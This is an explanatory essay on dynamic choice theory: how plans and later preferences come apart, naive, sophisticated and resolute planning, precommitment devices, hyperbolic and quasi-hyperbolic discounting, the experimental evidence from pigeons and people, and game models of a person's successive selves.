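# Dynamic Consistency, Precommitment, and Resolute versus Sophisticated Choice

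## What happens when a later self disagrees with the plan?

Dynamic choice theory is the branch of decision theory that studies agents who make a series of choices, where earlier choices affect which options they have later. Both philosophers and economists work on it. Much of it concerns the problem that a person can settle on a plan, meet nothing unexpected, and still not want to carry it out when the time comes.

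The usual illustration comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses has to sail past the island of the Sirens, whose singing makes any sailor who hears it want to stay. He would like to hear the song and then continue home to Ithaca, but he knows that the song will change what he wants. So he orders his crew to tie him to the mast, and to add more ropes if he begs them to let him go. He gets home, after some humiliation.

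Decision theorists draw such a story as a decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and chance events. A node is a point in the tree where the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. The tree for Ulysses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* has two nodes. At the first, before the voyage, he chooses between being tied to the mast and sailing free. If he sails free, he reaches the second, within earshot of the island, where he chooses between staying there and sailing home. If he is tied to the mast, he never faces the second choice. A plan specifies what to do at every choice node the agent might reach, so Ulysses has three plans: be tied to the mast, sail free and stay, or sail free and go home. Before the voyage, he most prefers to sail free and go home, and least prefers to sail free and stay.

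An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it ranks best at the start is still the one it ranks best at each later node the plan leads to. Ulysses is dynamically inconsistent because the plan he ranks best at the start takes him to a node where he would rather stay with the Sirens.

### One evening's television

Johanna Thoma's *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives an everyday example of the same tree, in which someone plans to stream one episode of a series during a break but, after watching it, would rather watch another. Thoma only ranks the options. The numbers below are illustrative, and we can use them to calculate how much each way of planning loses.

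Before you start watching TV one evening, you assign a value of 10 to watching one episode, 6 to watching none and 2 to watching two, because two would leave tomorrow's work unprepared. After the first episode, you assign 7 to watching a second and 5 to stopping. When the second is over, you return to your first ranking and wish you had stopped after one. You never think that none is better than one.

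People sometimes abandon a plan because they learn something new, but the disagreement at issue here arises without new information. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz asked whether people will keep to a plan when all their expectations about their future desires and means prove correct. George Ainslie, in *"Eyes Open" Self-Control*, uses the same condition to define impulsiveness, in which a person comes to prefer the option that is poorer by her usual standards without having learned anything new about its value.

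Suppose there is a one in four chance that your employer cancels tomorrow's work while you watch the first episode, and that watching two episodes would then be worth 12 to you. Decision theorists compare plans that involve chance by their expected utility, the average value of a plan's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Stopping after one episode regardless has an expected utility of 10. Stopping unless work is cancelled has an expected utility of ¼ × 12 + ¾ × 10 = 10.5, so it is the better plan. If work is cancelled and you keep watching, you are following that plan. If work isn't cancelled and you keep watching anyway, you have abandoned the plan in a way you could have foreseen, and only this second case is a failure of dynamic consistency. You would need a new decision tree for news of a kind you had never considered, and changing course because of it would not be inconsistent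 either.

A change in what you value conflicts with the plan only if it changes how you rank your options at a node the plan reaches. If watching one episode raised the value of a second to only 4, and stopping was worth 5, you would still stop. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which a consumer who plans spending over time never revises the plan, even though their tastes change. A single unchanging set of tastes would explain that plan equally well.

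### Three planners and a chooser who does not plan

Leave the employer out of it again, and keep the numbers 10, 6 and 2 for the evening, 7 and 5 for later.

A naive planner picks the best plan now without asking whether it will be carried out. As a naive planner, you compare 10, 6 and 2 and decide to watch one episode. Forty minutes later you compare 7 with 5 and let the next one start. By your original valuation, you end with 2, the worst of the three outcomes. Strotz called this kind of planner a "spendthrift" and studied him in a longer problem, spending a fixed stock of money over many years. Each time he reconsiders, he makes a new best plan for what is left, and he keeps to it only until he next reconsiders. His actual spending is made up of the opening stretches of different plans and may match none of them.

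A sophisticated planner predicts its own later choices and picks the best plan it will actually carry out. It uses backward induction, working out the last choice first, then the one before it given that prediction, and so on. After one episode you will prefer 7 to 5, so you will watch the second. Starting therefore means watching two, which your evening self values at 2. Not starting is worth 6, so you leave the television off. Strotz called this "consistent planning" and ascribed it to "the man with insight into his future unreliability". Getting 6 is better than getting 2, but Thoma points out that the result is odd, because you end up with no television although you preferred one episode to none at every moment of the evening.

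A resolute planner adopts the best plan and carries it out even where they would otherwise have come to prefer something else. You start the episode, feel the same pull toward the next one as a naive planner, and stop because that was the plan, which gives you a payoff of 10. Until the first episode ends, an observer couldn't tell you from a naive planner.

Precommitment is acting now to remove a later option or make it less attractive. Suppose a shop sells a timer that cuts the power after one episode and that you cannot override, at a price worth 1 to you. A sophisticated planner compares 2 for starting without the timer, 6 for not starting and 10 − 1 = 9 for starting with it, and buys the timer. A naive planner would refuse it at any price, wrongly expecting to stop after one episode and get the full 10 without it. A resolute planner would also refuse it, but with better reason, because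 they would stick to the plan.

A myopic chooser makes no plan and treats each choice as if it were the last. Offered an episode or nothing, they take the episode, and they do the same at every later offer. The outcome is the same as for a naive planner, and many sources, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, use "myopic" and "naive" interchangeably. But the mistakes are different. Suppose a two-part thriller has a tedious first half. You value both parts at 9, nothing at 6 and the first part alone at 4, and these values don't change as you watch. A naive planner watches both parts and gets 9. A myopic chooser compares 4 with 6 and never starts. Myopia can therefore harm someone whose ranking doesn't change, while naive planning does not.

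| Who | What they do in the original evening | Value by the evening's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic chooser | Accepts one episode, then another | 2 |
| Naive planner | Plans one, watches two | 2 |
| Sophisticated planner | Watches none | 6 |
| Sophisticated planner who can buy the timer | Buys it, watches one | 9 |
| Resolute planner | Plans one, watches one | 10 |

Every figure in the right-hand column uses the valuation you have in the evening, when you make the plan. By the valuation you have after the first episode, the naive planner gets the best available outcome and the resolute planner misses it. It would take a further argument to show that the evening's valuation is the one that counts.

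### Where the planners part company

The resolute planner differs from the others in rejecting separability, the principle that what is rational at a node depends only on what can still be reached from it. After the first episode you can still reach "one" and "two", which you value at 5 and 7. If separability is correct, only those options and their values matter, and it is irrelevant that you decided something else at eight o'clock. The sophisticated planner accepts separability and uses it at eight o'clock to predict the choice at nine. The resolute planner lets an earlier plan make a difference at a node even when it has changed nothing that lies ahead. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent may do that.

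They also disagree about which cases resolute choice is meant to cover. A resolute Ulysses would hear the song unbound and sail on, but the Stanford entry on decision theory denies that the doctrine was meant for him, since the song changes his attitudes. According to the entry, defenders of resolute choice mostly have in mind agents whose attitude to risk departs from expected utility and who need a way to live with that attitude over a series of choices. Thoma, by contrast, treats temptation as a central case and cites 1990s papers in which the philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen discuss it. The television example belongs to this wider use.

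Decision theorists often test a pattern of preferences by asking whether someone could exploit it. A money pump is a known series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an example set in 1955, in which a university dean has offered you a full professorship at $5,000. You would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much higher. But you prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate one, both for the prestige. Your preferences therefore form a cycle. The dean charges you $20 to switch from full to assistant professor, $20 to switch to associate and $20 to switch back to full. You end up with the original offer and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

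That professor is a myopic chooser. A planner who knew of all three offers would avoid being exploited by reasoning backwards. She would take the last offer if she reached it, so accepting the middle offer means ending as a full professor with $60 gone. She prefers being an assistant professor with $20 gone, so she accepts the dean's first offer, declines the second and stays an assistant professor, which she preferred to her original post. This is why the definition includes the word "known". Gustafsson points out that someone who loses money to a better-informed trader need not be irrational. An argument against a pattern of preferences has to work on an agent who sees the entire series of offers in advance, and he goes on to construct a series that exploits a professor with circular preferences even then.

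### What a timer is worth

In the television example, the value of precommitment depends on how likely you are to give in. A sophisticated planner who is certain of giving in would pay anything less than 4 for the timer, the difference between one episode and none. The Stanford entry's table for Ulysses also assumes certainty, setting the probability that he will choose the Sirens at 1, but this is a strong assumption. If you give in with probability *p*, starting without a timer is worth 10 − 8*p* to you in the evening. That beats staying away from the television whenever *p* is below one half, but it beats a timer at a price of 1 only when *p* is below one eighth. Someone who gives in only one time in five therefore still has good reason to buy the timer at that price.

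Removing an option is only one way to bind yourself. Strotz also mentions arranging a penalty for your future self, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone who hates breaking promises and promises a friend to put a fixed share of her pay into a retirement fund. After one episode, you value a second at 7 and stopping at 5, so any penalty that you would then feel as more than 2 is enough to stop you. Because it stops you, you never incur it. If making the promise itself has no downside, you end with 10, as much as the resolute planner.

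Strotz's article gives many examples of such arrangements, which economists call commitment devices. They include insurance policies, low-return savings schemes known as Christmas clubs, and his own habit of taking his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, even though he loses interest by doing so. He calls joining the army "perhaps the supreme device open to most people", with marriage as a possible exception.

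He was puzzled that people did not precommit more often. His explanation was that people don't know what they will want or what opportunities will arise, so they will give something up to keep options open as well as to close them. If your employer may cancel tomorrow's work, as in the earlier example, you can calculate which is better. A timer that you cannot override holds you to one episode, which is worth 9 whether or not the work is cancelled. Without the timer you will watch two, which is worth 12 if the work is cancelled and 2 if it is not. If the chance of cancellation is one in four, two episodes are worth 4.5 on average, so you buy the timer. If the chance is above seven in ten, the average exceeds 9 and you are better off without the timer, even though you know you will regret it on some evenings.

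### Where the ideas come from

People noticed the behaviour long before anyone had a theory of it. The economist Alfred Marshall remarked that the poor bought coal and alcohol in small amounts at retail when keeping a stock at home would have been cheaper, and Ainslie's *"Eyes Open" Self-Control* cites this as an early observation of people paying to forestall their own impulses. Strotz notes that Paul Samuelson, Friedrich Hayek and Maurice Allais had alluded to the problem, but his own article was the first to derive the need for commitment from the way people discount the future. He showed that the kind of planner he described will always confirm earlier plans only if they discount at a constant rate, and he thought most people are born discounting in some other way. According to Ainslie, economists did not immediately take up the idea.

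In June 1956, independently of Strotz, the economist Thomas Schelling published "An Essay on Bargaining", in which a negotiator gives up options to influence somebody else. A general who burns the bridges behind his own army cannot retreat, so an enemy who knows this has to take seriously his threat to stand and fight. Strotz's saver gives up options to constrain his own later self.

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond introduced the potential addict, who became the subject's other stock example. He would most like to try a drug and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and likes addiction least. Once he has tried the drug, however, he will prefer to continue. His preferences follow the same order as in the television case, but the stakes are higher. A naive planner becomes an addict, while a sophisticated one never tries the drug. Three years later the political theorist Jon Elster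 put Ulysses at the centre of *Ulysses and the Sirens*, a book on rationality and self-binding.

McClennen (1990) gives resolute choice a book-length defence in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. The book starts from several conditions on choice over time, each plausible alone, from which the usual principles of rational choice follow. The conditions can conflict, and when they are weakened to remove the conflict, the usual principles no longer follow. This leaves room for an agent who coordinates with its future self by keeping to a plan. The book credits Strotz with the distinction between myopic and sophisticated choice, and uses "myopic" for what this report calls the naive planner.

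### Why plans and later preferences come apart

The television case does not explain why you come to prefer the second episode. Strotz's explanation was discounting. Many people have a present bias, meaning that they give extra weight to what happens now relative to every later date, so they can come to prefer a small pleasure to a larger, later one once the small one is close. Someone who fully intends to save for retirement can, every payday, prefer one more small indulgence first.

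Attitudes to risk can also make a later self disagree with the plan, even without discounting. Shefrin (2025) notes that people put off until tomorrow what they could do today, and that they also plan which risks they will accept in different circumstances, then change their minds as those circumstances arise. For risk, the crucial assumption is independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, leaves their ranking unchanged. People whose preferences violate it may rank two gambles one way beforehand and the other way once part of the uncertainty has cleared up, even if they had allowed for that outcome. Etchart (2002) lists the apparent consequences, which are vulnerability to money pumps, choosing an option that is plainly worse than another on offer, and turning down free information. Ambiguity, which is uncertainty with unknown probabilities,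 can similarly make a later ranking differ from an earlier one.

In other cases the person's values change, as they do for Ulysses and the potential addict, so it is unclear whether the person should follow the earlier ranking.

A person can also abandon a plan without any change in preferences. The Stanford entry on dynamic choice retells the philosopher John Broome's case of Abraham, whom God has ordered to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are too different in value to weigh against each other, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. Abraham may then reasonably set out for the mountain and, at its foot, just as reasonably turn back. Yet setting out and turning back is definitely worse than staying at home, because by then the trip has damaged the trust between father and son.

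The remaining source of conflict is other people's predictions. In a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have formed the intention, the money will be in your account hours before the time to drink, and you need not drink to keep it. You would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you can see tonight that you won't drink it, it is hard to see how you can intend to.

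## Why do preferences reverse as a reward draws near?

Strotz traced the conflict between plans and later preferences to discounting, which means valuing a reward less the longer you have to wait for it. But even an extremely impatient person can never abandon a plan, as long as every extra week of waiting takes away the same proportion of a reward's value.

### Three discount functions

A discount function gives how much a reward delayed by time *t* is worth to you now, as a fraction of its full value. The exponential function is δᵗ, where δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.8 per week, a reward loses a fifth of its remaining value with each week of delay.

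Suppose you can have 100 on a certain day or 120 a week later, and your weekly discount factor δ is 0.8. If that day is today, you compare 100 with 120 × 0.8 = 96 and take the 100. If it is four weeks away, you compare 41 with 39 and still take the 100. A more patient person, with a δ of 0.9, prefers the 120 in both cases (108 to 100 today, 71 to 66 four weeks ahead). In general, a smaller reward *A* that is *t* weeks away is worth *A*δᵗ, and a larger reward *B* that arrives *s* weeks after it is worth *B*δᵗ⁺ˢ. Dividing both values by δᵗ leaves *A* and *B*δˢ, which don't depend on *t*, so your ranking stays the same as the rewards draw near.

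Psychologists often use the hyperbolic function 1/(1 + *kt*) instead, where a higher *k* means more impatience. With a *k* of 0.25 per week, the first week of delay reduces a reward's value by a fifth, but the fifth week reduces what is left by only a ninth. You would take 100 today over 120 next week, because the 120 is worth only 96 to you now. Four weeks before the 100 is available, the two rewards are worth 50 and 53.3, so you plan to wait for the 120. One week before, both are worth 80, and from then on you prefer the 100.

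The economist David Laibson proposed a simpler version in 1997, the quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta function. An immediate reward keeps its full value, and the value of a reward at any later time *t* is multiplied by βδᵗ, where β (beta) is a number below 1 that measures present bias. Suppose β is 0.7 and δ is 1. You would prefer 100 today to 120 next week, because the 120 is worth only 84 to you today. A month ahead, you would prefer the 120, because β reduces both rewards, to 70 and 84. With these numbers, if the later reward is between 100 and about 143, you would plan to wait for it but take the 100 when the day came.

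Under hyperbolic discounting, a person's preference can reverse while both rewards are still some way off, whereas under beta-delta discounting it reverses only when the sooner reward is immediate. Ainslie found people who would take $50 in three months over $100 in nine months, but not $50 in twelve months over $100 in eighteen. Neither choice included an immediate reward, which favours the hyperbola. Economists mostly use beta-delta anyway, because it reduces present bias to one number, β, and becomes exponential discounting when β is 1. But they have to decide how long "now" lasts, and that decision affects what they measure.

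### Pigeons

Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, gave six hungry pigeons a choice of two keys. Pecking the green key gave two seconds at a food hopper after a delay of *D* seconds, while pecking the white key gave four seconds after *D* + 4 seconds. Each trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the bird did, so choosing the smaller meal did not bring the next trial any sooner.

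With *D* at a hundredth of a second, all six birds preferred the smaller meal. The experimenters then raised *D* in steps to 12 seconds for three of the birds, and for the other three went straight to 12 seconds and lowered it in steps. At the longer delays, all six switched to the larger meal on most or all trials. When *D* returned to a hundredth of a second, four birds went back to the smaller meal and two kept choosing the larger one every time. A fixed discount curve can't account for those two birds' choices, but they may have learned something during the eleven-month experiment.

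Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*, tested whether pigeons would precommit. Their birds always took two seconds of grain immediately over four seconds of grain after a four-second delay. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two keys. One key led, after *T* seconds, to the choice just described, and the other led, after the same *T* seconds, only to the larger meal. When *T* was short, the pigeons kept the choice open and then took the smaller meal, but when *T* was long, they pecked the key that removed the choice.

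The birds need not have predicted their own weakness to choose this way, though the choice looks like sophisticated planning. A pigeon that always takes the immediate grain when it can will learn that the first key leads to a small meal and the second to a large one. At a long delay, a hyperbolic discounter prefers the large meal, so it pecks the second key. In a later experiment, reported in *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons that had committed themselves could still take the smaller meal but were punished for it, and they occasionally took it.

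These birds may also not have been weighing the future at all. According to *Reassessing intertemporal choice*, animals' choices in such experiments depend almost entirely on the delay before the food and hardly at all on the delay after it. In two pigeon experiments, the birds chose the larger, later meal only 3 percent of the time on average, although it contained three times as much food. A bird that ranked meals by food per second of waiting beforehand would compare 2/*D* with 4/(*D* + 4). It would take the small meal when *D* was below four seconds and the large one above that, so its preference would reverse much as those of Ainslie and Herrnstein's birds did. Such a rule might work well enough in the wild, where taking a meal usually lets an animal start looking for the next one.

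### People

Richard Thaler reported in 1981 that people regarded $15 now as equivalent to $30 in three months, $60 in a year or $100 in three years. At a constant discount rate, someone who needs $30 after three months would need $240 after one year and $61,440 after three years.

Myerson and Green (1995), in *Discounting of delayed rewards*, found that hyperbola-like functions described individual young adults' choices between hypothetical sums of money better than exponential ones. They added an exponent to the hyperbola, making it 1/(1 + *kt*)ˢ, where *s* allows for differences in how people perceive delays and amounts. The exponent helps fit Thaler's figures, because no single *k* in the plain hyperbola fits all three answers. A *k* of two thirds per month with an exponent of 0.63 reproduces the first two and gives about $114 for the third, where people had said $100.

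Such curves imply reversals, and experimenters have found them. Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, offered 36 people choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, and varied the delays to both. As the delays shortened, 34 of the 36 switched from the larger reward to the smaller. Collins, in *Exponential discounting anomalies*, describes a 1994 experiment with a similar result, which included choices such as $20 now or $50 in three months, and the same pair with a week added to each delay. But Ainslie notes that people did not reverse when experimenters paid small sums within a single session, though they did when the reward was relief from a loud noise, or when the delays ran to weeks, months or years.

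### Asking again four weeks later

Varying the delays before rewards shows how someone ranks a near pair and a distant pair, but not what that person will choose when the distant pair becomes near. *Time Consistency* (Halevy 2015) separates these two questions.

Suppose an experimenter asks you today how much you would want next week in place of $100 now, and you answer *a*. She also asks how much you would want in week five in place of $100 in week four, and you answer *b*. In week four she asks how much you would want the following week in place of $100 that day, and you answer *c*. Your preferences are stationary if *a* = *b*, meaning that only the gap between the rewards matters to you, not how far off they are. They are time invariant if *a* = *c*, meaning that you treat "now or next week" the same way whenever someone asks. They are time consistent if *b* = *c*, meaning that in week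 four you still agree with your earlier answer about those two dates.

Any two of these equalities imply the third. An experimenter who finds that *a* and *b* differ can conclude that you will abandon your plan only by assuming that *a* = *c*, and there is often no reason to assume this. *Time consistency and stationarity* gives the example of someone whose preferences about wine violate stationarity, but who never disagrees with their later self about whether to have wine on day 10.

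Halevy put the three questions to first-year students at the University of British Columbia, who attended weekly tutorials and so could easily collect delayed payments. They chose between $100 and sums from $99 to $110 a week later. Halevy paid some of them, picked at random, according to these choices and the rest according to a $10 version. The analysis covered the answers of 117 students.

| Answers | Students | Did near and distant pairs look different on the first day? | Did the student stand by the first-day answer? |
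|---|---|---|---|
| All three equal | 41 | No | Yes |
| *a* = *c*, *b* differs | 12 | Yes | No |
| *a* = *b*, *c* differs | 25 | No | No |
| *b* = *c*, *a* differs | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| All three differ | 24 | Yes | No |

A test on the first day alone would have misjudged about a third of the students. It would have missed 25 who later changed their minds and wrongly predicted that 15 others would. A standard present-biased person, whose β is the same every month, would be among the 12 students in the second row, but only three of those leaned toward the present. In all, 61 students gave a different answer in week four, and 37 of them had become less patient, which is not significantly different from an even split. If you ignore differences of a dollar, almost 60 percent of the students were time consistent.

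Halevy suggests that some of the others were short of cash. Twenty-five students took every immediate payment on at least one of the lists that offered $100 right away, including 18 of the 37 who became less patient. A student whose rent is due in week four may want the money that day without generally preferring immediate rewards.

The Psychologist describes a study in which a team led by Daniel Read also asked people twice. The team offered 201 Americans either $20 in three weeks or $21 in five weeks, and repeated the question three weeks later, when the $20 was imminent. People chose the $20 slightly less often the second time. If they had discounted only through β, anyone with a β below about 0.95 would have planned to wait and then taken the $20.

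### Rewards that may not arrive

People may prefer an immediate reward because they doubt that a later one will be paid. Suppose you think there is a 30 percent chance that an experimenter will not pay what she has promised. Then $100 now is worth 100 to you and $120 next week is worth 84, so you take the $100. If both payments are moved a month later, both are promises, worth 70 and 84, so you plan to wait for the $120. These are the figures that a β of 0.7 produced, although you give no extra weight to the present. If you learn over the month that she keeps her promises, you will compare 100 with 120 when the first payment is due, and wait as you had planned.

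Halevy offers this explanation for the 15 students whose first-day answers differed but who did not later change them. About half were more patient over the distant pair, as distrust would make them. The rest were less patient, and he suggests they may have expected to miss more classes towards the end of term.

Uncertainty about whether rewards will last can even produce the entire hyperbolic discount curve. Suppose that rewards disappear at a constant weekly rate, λ, that you don't know. A reward then lasts *t* weeks with probability e^(−λ*t*). If your probability distribution for λ is exponential with mean *k*, you give a reward a chance of exactly 1/(1 + *kt*) of lasting *t* weeks. With *k* at 0.25 again, you would choose 100 today over 120 next week, but plan to wait for the 120 if both rewards were four weeks further away. If both are still on offer after four weeks, you have evidence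 that rewards like these don't vanish quickly. You now put the chance that the 120 will last one more week at 89 percent, which makes it worth about 107, so you wait as planned. Your choices are dynamically consistent even though your discount curve was hyperbolic on the first day.

### Money and effort

Money is an awkward reward for measuring patience because people don't have to spend it when they receive it. If you can borrow or draw on savings, you should choose whichever payment is worth more at the market rate of interest and decide separately when to spend it. Your choice then reflects the interest rate you face, not your tastes.

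In *Working Over Time* (2013), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger therefore asked people to schedule tedious work, which they could not borrow or save. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks and analysed the choices of 80. The tasks, which each took under a minute, were transcribing lines of blurry Greek letters and completing rows in Tetris. In week 1 the participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at several exchange rates. For example, one task in week 2 might replace half a task in week 3, or one and a half. In week 2 they divided the same work again. A random draw decided which of their choices took effect, and everyone who completed the study received $100 in week 7, regardless of when they had done the work.

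The participants assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2 when they planned a week ahead, and 24.1 when week 2 arrived. The researchers estimated β at 0.888 for work and, with 75 of the same people, at 0.974 for money. If δ is 1, someone with a β of 0.888 prefers 100 today to anything under about 113 next week, and someone with a β of 0.974 prefers it to anything under about 103.

Individuals varied widely around these averages. By the researchers' criterion, 56 percent of people were present-biased about work and 33 percent about money, but 29 percent did more work on the day than they had planned. Present bias about work was almost uncorrelated with present bias about money, so people who put off work were not noticeably more likely to take money early. This counts against treating β as a stable trait. However, participants who later accepted a free commitment device had postponed more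 work than those who declined it, which would be surprising if the changes were just careless errors.

Halevy doubts that the gap between work and money is real. The participants made their first choices in the laboratory and their later ones online, and the draw gave the earlier choices a 10 percent chance of counting and the later ones 90 percent. People's choices are sensitive to such odds. He reports that when the same team removed the difference in odds in a follow-up, the change in planned work was significant only at high interest rates. The economist Matthew Gibson tested how people who had put off work responded to information about their past choices, and rejected the hypothesis that present bias is the only source of inconsistency. His results are consistent with people being too optimistic when they plan.

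### Impatience or arithmetic

Exponential discounting requires calculating compound interest, which is hard to do in your head. Suppose you want your money to grow by 10 percent a week. You would need $110 next week in place of $100 now, and $259 after ten weeks. If you add 10 percent of the original sum each week instead, you get $110 after one week but only $200 after ten. This discounts future money by the function 1/(1 + 0.1*t*), a hyperbola, and an observer would think that you grow more patient at long delays. You may also reverse your choices later, since you make the same mistake from each new starting point. A calculator would correct the mistake, but a timer or a locked savings account would not.

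The economists Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea argue that much of the evidence for hyperbolic discounting comes from difficulties of this kind. They removed the waiting by asking people to value sums that shrank by a known percentage over several steps but were paid out immediately. People's valuations showed the same hyperbolic pattern as their choices about delayed money, even though the task did not involve patience.

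This is a good explanation for studies like Thaler's, where people compare sums over months and years. It is less convincing for the Berkeley work, where the two dates were always a week apart and nobody had to compound anything. Nor can a misremembered formula explain why pigeons' preferences reverse.

### Recent estimates

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles, all using the method of the Berkeley study, in which people divide a budget of money or work between two dates. On average people were present-biased, but the estimates varied widely. There was modest selective reporting, with estimates showing present bias more likely to be published. Whether the reward was money or something else explained more of the variation than any other factor, though it explained less after correcting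 for selective reporting. In the studies that used money, the estimates also depended on how soon people received a payment described as "current".

Reddinger (2025) suggests a further reason why estimates vary. Workers divided thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days before the workday and again when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the immediate consequence of a choice was certain than when it was not. In the Berkeley study, each choice made in week 2 had only a 9 percent chance of taking effect. If Reddinger is right, people who know they will have to start work in a few minutes may be considerably more biased than a β of 0.888 implies. β would also depend on whether the reward is certain, whereas Laibson's function treats it as fixed. This evidence comes from one experiment in a job market paper.

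## Can a person's successive selves be modelled as players in a game?

A sophisticated planner predicts its own later choices much as a chess player predicts an opponent's replies. Economists model this by treating a person as a separate player in each period, so a ten-day problem becomes a game with ten players who move in turn. Each player cares about later days but gives extra weight to its own day.

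A solution to the game, called a subgame-perfect equilibrium, specifies what each self will do after anything earlier selves might have done. No self can gain by departing from it, given what later selves will do. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, uses this equilibrium to study how a consumer spreads spending over time. He took the beta-delta function from Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak's 1968 model of altruism between generations, and he cites Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari (1973) among those who had already treated a consumer's selves as players.

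Laibson's consumer has two accounts that pay the same interest, but money in one of them takes a period to withdraw. Today's self can therefore use that account to keep tomorrow's self from spending the savings. If banks make all savings instantly available, today's self can no longer do this, and Laibson suggests that this kind of financial innovation may have caused the decline in American savings rates.

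### Four Saturdays

O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) solves the game for someone who must do a task exactly once and cannot commit in advance to a date. Suppose you go to the cinema every Saturday, and the next four films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to you. You also have to spend one of those Saturdays writing a report. The report is equally valuable whenever you finish it, so the only difference between the dates is which film you miss. Your β is one half, so each self counts its own Saturday in full and later ones at half.

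Someone without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst film. If you are a naive planner, you compare missing a film worth 3 now with missing one worth 5 next week, which counts as only 2.5, so you go to the cinema and plan to write the report next week. You put it off again the following week, when you compare 5 with half of 8, and the week after that, when you compare 8 with half of 13. On the last Saturday you have to write it, and you miss the best film.

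As a sophisticated planner, you reason backwards from the end. Your third self will go to the cinema, because 8 is more than half of 13. Your second self therefore knows that if it doesn't write the report, your fourth self will have to, a loss that your second self counts as 6.5. It would rather give up 5, so it writes the report. Your first self knows this, so it goes to the cinema and leaves the report for next week.

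Now suppose you have a coupon for one film and can't afford any others. The films showing over the next four weeks are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to you, in that order. Without present bias, you would wait for the last one. With present bias, you value any later film at half its worth. As a naive planner, you wait two weeks expecting to see the best film, then take 8 over half of 13. As a sophisticated planner, you know that your third self would do this, so your second self would take 5 over half of 8. Your first self therefore takes 3 over half of 5.

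| Planner | Film missed to write the report | Film seen with the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 3 | 13 |
| Naive | 13 | 8 |
| Sophisticated | 5 | 3 |

Foresight helps with the report but hurts with the coupon, because holding out today has little point if you expect to give in next week. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in this kind of problem a sophisticated planner never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences. Acting earlier helps if you would otherwise delay too long, but it can hurt if you are already tempted to act too soon. Foresight can even make someone do an unpleasant task too early. In another of their examples, a student should write a paper on Saturday but writes a worse one on Friday night, because he knows he would otherwise watch football until Sunday.

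Even a small bias can cause large losses. Suppose β is 0.9, and a chore takes 10 units of effort today and 10 percent more each week until a deadline 25 weeks away. Next week's effort always counts as 1 percent less than today's, so a naive planner delays until the deadline and spends 108 units. A sophisticated planner delays one week and spends 11. If the 10 units are instead a reward that grows at the same rate, the sophisticated planner takes it immediately, while the naive planner waits until a week before the deadline and gets 98.

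O'Donoghue and Rabin judge these outcomes from an imaginary moment before the first week, when all weeks count equally. The choice of viewpoint makes little difference here. The philosopher Natalie Gold points out in *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory* that missing the best film is the worst outcome for every self except the third, for whom it is the second worst.

### Rules without an enforcer

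Both cinema games have a single solution, because each has a last Saturday from which to reason backwards. O'Donoghue and Rabin also assume that an indifferent self acts immediately, which settles any ties. Without a last date, the same game can have many solutions.

Suppose that every night, forever, staying up late is worth 2 to you and makes the next day worse by 3. If your β is ½ and your δ is 0.9 a day, the net value to you of staying up tonight is 2 − ½ × 0.9 × 3 = 0.65. If you expect your later selves to stay up whatever you do, you do better by staying up too, so staying up every night is an equilibrium.

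Suppose instead that all your selves follow the rule of going to bed on time if every earlier self did, and staying up late otherwise. A lapse still gains you 0.65 tonight, but it now also leads to endless late nights, each a net loss of 0.7. Discounted to tonight, these losses total ½ × 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 3.15. No self gains by lapsing, so this rule is also an equilibrium, as is one that allows late nights on Saturdays.

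Personal rules are rules that people impose on themselves without outside enforcement. A rule to go to bed on time, for example, may rest on the threat that one late night will end the rule for good. This threat is weak, because after a lapse tomorrow's self would do better to start the rule again than to stay up late every night. If you expect this tonight, you can lapse without consequence. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) raises this objection and adds that a game with infinitely many equilibria doesn't determine which one a person will follow.

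In Ainslie's account of personal rules, people treat today's choice as a sign of what they will choose on similar occasions, so in effect they choose for the whole series. The hyperbolic discounter in the previous section took 100 today over 120 next week. Suppose she faces the same choice in each of five weeks and has to decide all five now. The five smaller rewards are worth 354 to her and the five larger ones 358, so she chooses to wait. An exponential discounter's ranking would stay the same however many choices were bundled together.

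Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment in which Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested whether merely expecting to face a choice again has this effect. For each participant, they first found a smaller sum that the person preferred today over a larger one in six days, but not when both were ten days further off. They then offered the immediate choice again, telling participants that it would come up four more times and that they could choose differently each time. A third switched to the larger sum. When the experimenters suggested that the first choice was the best guide to the later ones, 46 percent switched, but the increase was not significant in a sample of that size. When participants had to choose once for all five occasions, 84 percent switched.

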